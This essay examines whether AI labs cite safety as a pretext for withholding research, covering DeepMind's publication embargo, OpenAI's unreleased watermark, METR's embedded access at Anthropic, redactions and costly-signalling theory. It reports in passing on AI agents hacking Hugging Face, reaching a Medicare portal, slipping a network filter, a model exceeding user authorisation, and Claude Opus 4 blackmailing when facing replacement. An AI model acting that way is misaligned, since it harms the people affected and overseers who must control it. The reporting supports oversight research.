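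In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most new results private by default and publish them only if it saw a specific reason to, usually a benefit for safety. It worried that a better understanding of AI would help people build powerful systems sooner. So a group with nothing to sell can sincerely want to hide general AI research, and a frontier lab could hide a training method for the same reason. But MIRI's motives may also have been mixed. Privacy saved it the work of writing papers and made it harder for outsiders to notice when the research was going badly. In 2020 MIRI said that the research had largely failed.

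It is harder to tell why a lab withholds jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A lab could not sell a working jailbreak, and publishing one would help people misuse the model, but it would also embarrass the lab. Once the lab has fixed the flaw, embarrassment is the main reason left for silence, so a lab that never describes even old jailbreaks may be protecting its reputation, unless the same trick still works on other companies' models.

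None of the 13 companies in the index published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. Danger is a plausible reason, since the test prompts could help attackers and even IBM withheld them. But eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. This supports the view that a lab can often summarize a sensitive subject without much risk.

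### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on how DeepMind decides which research to publish and when. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, were subject to a six-month embargo.

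DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers seems to select them by their value to competitors. A rule meant to prevent misuse would more likely single out dangerous subjects, such as biology or hacking, whether or not they were valuable to Google. DeepMind may have separate checks for those subjects.

Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites a report in which a current researcher says: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Most people would call the paper harmless and extremely valuable, so they would see a commercial motive in hiding a similar one today. Someone who shares MIRI's worry might call it dangerous as well, because it sped up the development of powerful AI. It isn't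 clear from the quotation which concern the researcher had in mind, although the rest of the report is about competition.

According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defends the rules by saying that they give researchers clearer guidance early on about what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Clear guidance is useful whatever the motive for the restrictions, and the number of papers published doesn't show which papers DeepMind held back.

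The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Researchers at Zeki, which studies where AI experts work, told Fortune that the stricter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who want to do research. But 25 percent of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, which also keep many secrets, so freedom to publish can't have been their only concern.

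### OpenAI's text watermark

A lab can also withhold a safety tool, which a safety motive would normally lead it to release. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT, a hidden pattern in the text that a detector can recognise. It could help teachers catch students who pass off ChatGPT's work as their own. According to The Decoder's summary of the report (2024), people at OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one.

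The report also says, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2024)), that a survey for OpenAI in April 2023 found that people around the world supported, by four to one, a tool for detecting AI text. But OpenAI also found that almost a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by such a tool. Columbia Journalism Review adds that in 2023 OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House they would develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, with watermarking given as the example.

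OpenAI gave its own reasons on August 4, as the story broke, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and usually survived paraphrasing, but that anyone could easily get round it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It feared the watermark would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language. It said it had put images and audio first because they were riskier. It also said that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text.

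These are reasonable objections, but OpenAI did not apply the first one to images. Earlier in 2024 it had begun attaching information about their origin to DALL-E 3 images, even though, as it said in the same post, people could remove it. Ease of removal is therefore not enough to explain why OpenAI held back the text watermark. The risk of false alarms is a better explanation, because a student wrongly accused of cheating has more to lose than someone whose picture is mislabelled. But the difference also fits a commercial motive, since the survey suggested that labelling text would drive users away.

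OpenAI's update didn't mention the survey. Companies rarely volunteer that they are worried about losing customers, so the omission is only weak evidence of pretext.

In October 2026, OpenAI updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to say that it was extending its labelling work to text in the European Union, to comply with the EU's AI Act. It didn't say whether it would use the 2024 watermark. If OpenAI's motives are commercial, we would expect it to comply, because a company loses fewer customers by labelling when its competitors must label too. But a lab with sincere doubts about watermarks would also obey the law. It will be more useful to see whether OpenAI labels text in places where no law requires it.

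### Unpublished safety research

Some AI safety researchers suspect that labs also withhold the results of their safety research. A lab might do this to sell a more reliable product than its rivals. It might also want to avoid bad publicity, or fear that regulators will require everyone, including the lab, to adopt a method once it is public.

People concerned about labs' secrecy accept that innocent explanations may account for most unpublished work. Writing a paper takes a lot of time, and many results are too minor to justify it. A lab may reward staff for improving the product and not for publishing. Some research, such as a study of how to get round a model's safeguards, could help people cause harm.

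Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company's safety work focused on practical risks such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm, and that most of it was not published. Labs could have different reasons for withholding different kinds of safety work. A lab might withhold a study of whether its model helps people make biological weapons because publishing it would be dangerous. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks would be valuable to rivals, because it also makes the model a better programmer. Publishing a finding that a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it would not help anyone cause harm, but it could lead to lawsuits.

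Harmless but embarrassing findings of that kind are the ones to look for, but few published papers cover such subjects. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. A keyword search found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the companies' legal liabilities. The share was only 6 percent at the universities, which have no chatbots to sell, so the difference is too small to show that companies are hiding much. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outside researchers can't get companies' data on how people use their products, which may explain why universities publish so little on these subjects.

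Labs sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which it was about to be replaced. No law required Anthropic to publish the result, and it got a lot of bad press for doing so. A lab that cared only about sales would have been less likely to publish it, although Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab and may have expected its candour to help its reputation in the long run.

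## What labs share in confidence

A lab that withholds something only because criminals or hostile states could misuse it should be willing to show it to an outsider who can keep a secret. For example, if OpenAI hides a list of its model's weak points from hackers, it could still show the list to AISI, the British safety institute, which sells no chatbot and has strong reasons not to leak. If OpenAI refused, it would probably be worried that the list might reach a rival, turn up in a lawsuit or embarrass the company, since the danger of publication wouldn't explain the refusal.

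The remaining safety reason for refusing is that the outsider may have poor security. METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's rules for guarding what labs tell it, which include six levels of confidentiality.

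A lab that sincerely doubts outside evaluators' security can say what measures would satisfy it. After incidents involving Claude, Anthropic set security requirements for outside evaluators and resumed external cybersecurity tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A lab can also have evaluators work in its offices on its computers. If it still refuses to show them something, concern about their security is a much weaker excuse.

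A lab's willingness to share in confidence is weaker evidence of its motives than a refusal, because a lab that cares only about money loses little by showing a government a model it will start selling next month.

### From promises to access

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, several leading labs agreed that governments should help test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to do.

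Private evaluators were in a similar position. In a 2024 discussion of the LessWrong forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio wrote that the organization would like to test models for biological risks before release, but that it was up to the labs to arrange this. METR had tested models for some labs, but it wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

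Clark had a point about the difficulty, since engineers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release. But access improved quickly. In August 2024 the US institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year the American and British institutes had tested models from both companies before release. Labs have shared more as their models have become more dangerous, which suggests that fear of leaks was not the main obstacle in early 2024, though the institutes may also have become better at protecting what they receive.

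The table lists the main things four labs are known to have shared. "Reasoning" means the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers.

| Lab | Shared with government institutes | Shared with private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models before release; prototypes of safeguards and descriptions of how they work; versions of models without safeguards | METR: unredacted risk reports, test scores of unreleased models, some details of training, staff interviews. SecureBio: a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
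| OpenAI | Models before release; prototypes of safeguards; versions of models without safeguards; the reasoning of a model that monitors for misuse | METR: reasoning from GPT-5. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit: records of the Hugging Face hack, and access to its system for monitoring agents |
| Google DeepMind | Early access to Gemini 3 for AISI; models and data for joint safety research | METR: model access for a trial risk assessment |
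| Meta | Weights of its Llama models, which anyone can download | METR: model access for a trial risk assessment |

METR also lists Amazon, but not xAI, among the companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments. Labs may have shared more than this, because they often can't disclose what they shared in confidence or that they shared it.

Most of what the institutes received is dangerous and has some commercial value. A model without safeguards would be very useful to a criminal, and a description of the safeguards would help people get round them. By sharing these things, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were not using danger as an excuse to keep everyone out. But neither institute can turn what it receives into a competing product, so the labs took little commercial risk. Sharing also brings them influence, because a government that learns how to test AI from a few labs may come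 to share their view of which dangers matter, and will probably be willing to talk to them.

A lab takes a bigger risk when it shares information with a regulator that can fine it. The New Claw Times (2026), a small news site, reported that in May 2026 OpenAI had promised the European Commission preview access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to give the Commission access to Claude Mythos. The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, so Anthropic may have worried about its legal position. It may also have thought Mythos too dangerous to share more widely.

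### METR's place at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture would stay off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

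METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information, but only if it falls into narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic would therefore risk public criticism from METR if it removed something merely because it was embarrassing.

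METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking control over evaluators' publications on October 5, according to people who spoke to Reuters, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8. If public safety had required that control, Anthropic could hardly have given it up within ten days. Anthropic disputed the account, saying that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their conclusions and publications, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from new evaluators while they learned how its models work.

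The labs' other proposals were aimed mainly at rivals. One would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would help keep one lab's methods from reaching another, but it would do little to keep information from terrorists. Anthropic has acknowledged both motives. When it announced the METR arrangement, it said that some of its safety information could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

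The ban on seeing the architecture is harder to interpret. METR doesn't build competing models, so the test points to a commercial motive, but an architecture is also harder to steal when fewer people know it. The ban may also limit what METR can check, because a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down depends partly on its architecture. Anthropic has argued that one of its models was unlikely to do serious harm partly because that ability was limited.

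Six people also can't check very much. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. In his view, six researchers are a pilot and will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

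### METR's verdicts on redactions

METR had been judging Anthropic's redactions for a year before the embedding. In October 2025 it reviewed a trial version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts an AI model carries out on its own initiative (METR, 2025). METR saw the full text and judged the redactions justified on balance. It also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions its judgement would depend on, but could not publish the answers.

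METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought the labels mostly fair, but said that one of the four intellectual property redactions was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also concerned Anthropic's own security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

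Like Anthropic's answers to the transparency index, these mostly commercial labels count against the charge that it uses safety as a pretext. But METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out the other information it had shared privately, some of which was important. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it was similar to the previous model. After learning privately how the model's scale and training had changed, METR concluded that the changes might be too large for that argument to give strong assurance. Someone who read only Anthropic's report couldn't have checked this.

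Anthropic's redactions became a much bigger problem in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and had seen test scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR admitted that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

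The blogger thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers know that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months and had little confidence in this conclusion, but they therefore can't judge the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

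It is almost impossible for outsiders to separate McCandlish's two reasons. Anyone who could use the roadmap is a competitor, so any use of it that he fears on safety grounds should also worry him commercially. The safety argument would also cover nearly any research secret a frontier lab has. It may still be correct, and people who worry about the pace of AI would want a lab to take it seriously.

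Anthropic partly passed the confidence test by showing METR the evidence. It could also show the same evidence to AISI or CAISI, which could then say whether they agreed with METR, without giving rivals a roadmap. If Anthropic refused, the most likely reasons would be fear of regulation or of a leak.

McCandlish said the study was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators, so the rules announced in October may not have covered it. A better test of those rules will come when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep secret.

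### Whether METR is independent

If METR is too friendly with Anthropic, Anthropic risks less by showing it secrets, and sharing them is weaker evidence of a safety motive. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders are linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. METR responds that it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. But the companies give it free access to their models, which it needs for its work.

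In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed accusation: that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly supports METR, through foundations he funds, with wealth that includes Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, wrote that his organisation did not receive the shares.

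Even if Bass is right about the money, that doesn't show that METR goes easy on Anthropic. METR's published work is better evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also thought that a survey of Anthropic's staff, one of the main pieces of evidence, was little help in judging the overall risk. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have criticised the details and accepted the conclusion. METR did roughly that in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, though its criticisms there were serious and it may have accepted the conclusion because it agreed with it.

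Evaluators' dependence on access may be a bigger problem than money. Labs choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood reported on the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

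### What OpenAI has done since its pledge

In September 2026, OpenAI agreed that outside evaluators should have "editorial independence", days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. When Reuters asked about the negotiations the following month, OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic has promised that METR can also say whether a redaction was justified.

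OpenAI has let evaluators see some embarrassing things. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at the company investigating the Hugging Face hack, but made three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI may have been reluctant to hand over the transcripts, or may have had trouble finding them. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got.

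On October 22 METR published the results of another visit, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's willingness to let outsiders publish this is some evidence of a safety motive, because it gained little from the publicity and customers might have reacted badly. But the visit is more like the test a METR employee did at Anthropic in March than the standing arrangement Anthropic announced in October.

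OpenAI also redacted parts of the GPT-5 evaluation that METR published in 2025. The redactions covered details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

### Laws that make labs name their reasons

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. When they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

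This makes pretext riskier, because an investigator who later obtains the full text can check the lab's stated reason for removing a passage. If a passage removed for "public safety" turns out to contain only a marketing plan, that is strong evidence of pretext. A lab that names trade secrets has admitted a commercial motive. But the law doesn't require an outsider like METR to check the reasons when a lab removes a passage, and a lab can give two grounds for one passage when both are plausible. The commercially sensitive passage in the Opus 4.6 report, which METR said contained no intellectual property, would fit the law's grounds only if it counted as a trade secret.

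Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the European Commission's AI Office their full risk reports, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, without sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken safeguards. EU law requires the AI Office to keep the reports confidential. A company that worries only about misuse has little reason to object to this arrangement, unless it doubts the AI Office's security. A company that worries about fines has more reason to object, because the AI Office can use the reports against it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Its objections concerned liability and the burden of regulation, and it did not claim that telling the AI Office about its models would be dangerous.

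Signatories to the Code must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Once sharing is compulsory, evidence of a lab's motives will have to come from what it shares beyond the legal minimum and how hard it resists sharing the rest.

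### Sharing with rivals

A lab that tells a rival about a danger may help it improve a competing product, so labs have more to lose by sharing with rivals than with a government. Labs share with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Much of this sharing is in their own interest, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on the others'.

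Antitrust law gives labs a legitimate reason not to tell each other everything. American law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and exchanging prices, costs or release plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Agreeing to delay new models would be riskier still. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Antitrust is therefore a poor reason for a lab not to warn a competitor about a flaw in the competitor's safeguards, though it is a good reason to keep launch dates private.

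In the summer of 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. According to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, and its technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It blocked a use that helped a rival's business, without claiming that this use was dangerous, while still allowing one that might make the rival's models safer.

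That August the two companies published the results of testing each other's models for problems such as flattering users or helping them do harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each had relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned as its own, a result unlikely to help it sell Claude. But the tests covered only models that were already public, and Anthropic did not have access to GPT-5 during the testing, so neither company had to reveal much about what it would sell next.

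### Telling the Australian government

The confidence test is most useful when the information is embarrassing to the lab and the outsider needs it. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on September 10, ten to forty days later.

No one had a safety reason to keep this from the government, which needed to know in order to protect the portal. A private warning would not have helped criminals, though a public description of the flaw could have. A lab concerned only with safety would be expected to warn the government quickly and publish the details after the flaw was fixed. Fear of legal claims or bad publicity would better explain a delay, as would the need to find out what had happened, because an agent's logs can be long and confusing and a false alarm to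 a foreign government would be embarrassing.

Other rules give an idea of how long a report should take. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Signatories to the EU's Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules don't cover an Australian portal, and OpenAI may have met the 15-day limit if it learned of the access at the end of August.

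OpenAI's internal records could show what caused the delay. If its engineers spent the time reconstructing what the agent had done, the delay was probably innocent. If they understood the incident within a day or two and the company then spent weeks discussing its legal exposure, the motive was commercial. Without the records, outsiders can still check whether OpenAI takes longer to report embarrassing incidents than others that are just as complicated.

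## What secrecy and restraint cost the labs

Giving up sales is stronger evidence of a safety motive than sharing secrets in confidence, because a lab that cares only about profit would not give up sales unless it expected something in return.

A lab usually loses little by keeping secrets. If Google keeps a training method to itself, it may lose some researchers who want to publish and some customers who want to know what they are buying, but a purely commercial company would accept those losses to protect its lead. The cost test is therefore little help with trade secrets. It is more useful for judging restraint, which means deciding not to build, use or sell something, and the publication of facts that a profit-seeking company would prefer to hide.

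### Why cost can reveal a motive

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 in money and effort, but costs the productive worker only a half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5, and doesn't bother. Employers can then use education to tell who is productive, even if it teaches nothing useful.

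The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government that wants others to believe it will defend an ally can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not it fights. Or it can tie its hands by promising in public to fight, so that voters will punish it if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this made war more likely. Leaders in the model also never bluffed, though Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes seem to.

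Tying one's hands with a promise works only if someone will notice when the promise is broken and punish whoever broke it. A government answers to voters, while a lab's promises about safety have a looser audience of employees, customers, regulators and journalists.

### The CSET brief and its comparison of two labs

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), applied these ideas to AI and added two mechanisms to Fearon's pair. The table gives an example of how a lab might use each of the four.

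| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test every model before release | A vague promise is hard to break |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a more secure computing system to protect weights | The spending may also protect profits |
| Installment costs | Again and again in the future | Hosting outside evaluators year after year | The lab can stop once people lose interest |
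| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Research into how models work internally | If the research improves the product, it may cost nothing in the end |

The brief compared OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with Anthropic's release of Claude, both in March 2023. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, a long document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The three researchers thought other specialists had valued the card. But they thought it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released a similar product. The researchers classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and thought it made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

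Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared in October 2023, though she wrote it as a CSET researcher. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her about it. In November the board dismissed him, with Toner's support, but he returned within days and she lost her seat. Her position is no reason to suspect that she wrote the brief to promote OpenAI, since directors seldom publish comparisons that favour a competitor. But she may already have had a low opinion of OpenAI's management, and the brief relied on Anthropic's own explanation of why it had waited.

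### How large the cost has to be

A cost separates sincere labs from insincere ones if only the sincere ones are willing to pay it. Suppose that holding back a model improves any lab's reputation, which brings recruits, customers and goodwill from governments, and that this is worth 3 to both kinds of lab. A sincere lab also cares about the harm it prevents, and values the added safety at 5. An insincere lab values it at 1, because even a company that cares only about profit would rather not be sued over a disaster. The sincere lab gains 8 in total and the insincere lab gains 4. The signal separates them when:

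reputation + safety's value to the insincere lab < cost ≤ reputation + safety's value to the sincere lab

With these numbers, the cost must be more than 4 and no more than 8.

| Cost of holding back | Sincere lab | Insincere lab | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back | Nothing |
| 6 | Holds back | Releases | Which kind of lab it is |
| 9 | Releases | Releases | Nothing |

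A lab that refuses to make an enormous sacrifice may still be sincere about safety, so critics can't show that it is faking concern just by naming something it would not give up.

Restraint that costs slightly less than 4 can still be evidence of sincerity, because people give a lab less credit when they know that insincere labs might hold back too. Suppose half of all labs are sincere, and an insincere lab that holds back gains 1 plus a reputation worth 3 multiplied by the probability that the lab is sincere. At a cost of 3.5, an insincere lab breaks even when that probability is five-sixths, which happens if one in five insincere labs holds back. A sincere lab is then five times as likely to hold back as an insincere one. At a cost of 2.5 or less, all the insincere labs hold back too, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

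The relevant cost is the lab's total cost minus any benefits the formula doesn't already count. If a delay costs a lab 6 in lost sales but saves it 3 in computing, its net cost is 3.

A lab's reputation also has value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible behaviour attracts staff and customers until other companies copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies that care only about recruitment will behave more responsibly. That is good for safety, but it makes responsible behaviour weaker evidence of sincerity. In the example, if reputation were worth 6, an insincere lab would gain 7 from holding back, and only costs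 above 7 and up to 11 would separate sincere labs from insincere ones.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by some estimates it had 100 million monthly users within two months. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to make the industry's best-known product.

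But few people expected a chatbot to be so popular, and OpenAI itself introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. How much a decision reveals about a lab's motives depends on what the lab expected to lose by it, and Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. Anthropic was also small, and would have needed engineers and a lot of computing power to serve the public. And it told the story after ChatGPT's success had made its restraint look more impressive. Internal documents from 2022 showing that executives expected large sales and held Claude back anyway would be much better evidence.

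Some critics doubt that Anthropic's delay did much to slow the race, because people at OpenAI may have heard how good Claude was. Even if the critics are right, the delay's limited effect wouldn't show why Anthropic chose it.

### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

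OpenAI went further in September. According to its incident report, an agent in training slipped past a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use that let those models operate software tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

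These pauses were probably expensive. OpenAI could have moved some of the idle chips to serving customers, but it couldn't get back the research time. But a purely commercial company would probably have paused too, at least for a while, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than their cost suggests. It would be more informative to know how long OpenAI kept the September pause going after public attention moved on.

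On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably kept to what users authorised it to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

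OpenAI still launched GPT-6.1 Sol, so shelving Astra cost it only the extra revenue Astra would have earned. Astra's fault was also a commercial problem, because businesses don't want an agent with access to their email and accounts to go beyond its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have held the model back to avoid refunds and bad reviews. The safety explanation would be much stronger if customers had wanted Astra as it was and OpenAI had refused to sell it.

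### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had moved earlier.

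Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of a safety motive than OpenAI's pauses, because an insincere lab would have had less reason to delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. The delay would look more like OpenAI's pauses if an undisclosed discovery did force it.

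A rough estimate of the cost starts with Anthropic's revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts it at $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, which is a guess, and that a delay in training delays the launch by the same amount. A quarter has 13 weeks, so:

$16.96 billion × 6/13 × 0.10 ≈ $0.8 billion

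The cost is about $0.4 billion with a 5 percent lift and about $2.3 billion with a 30 percent lift. The larger figure is under 2 percent of the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

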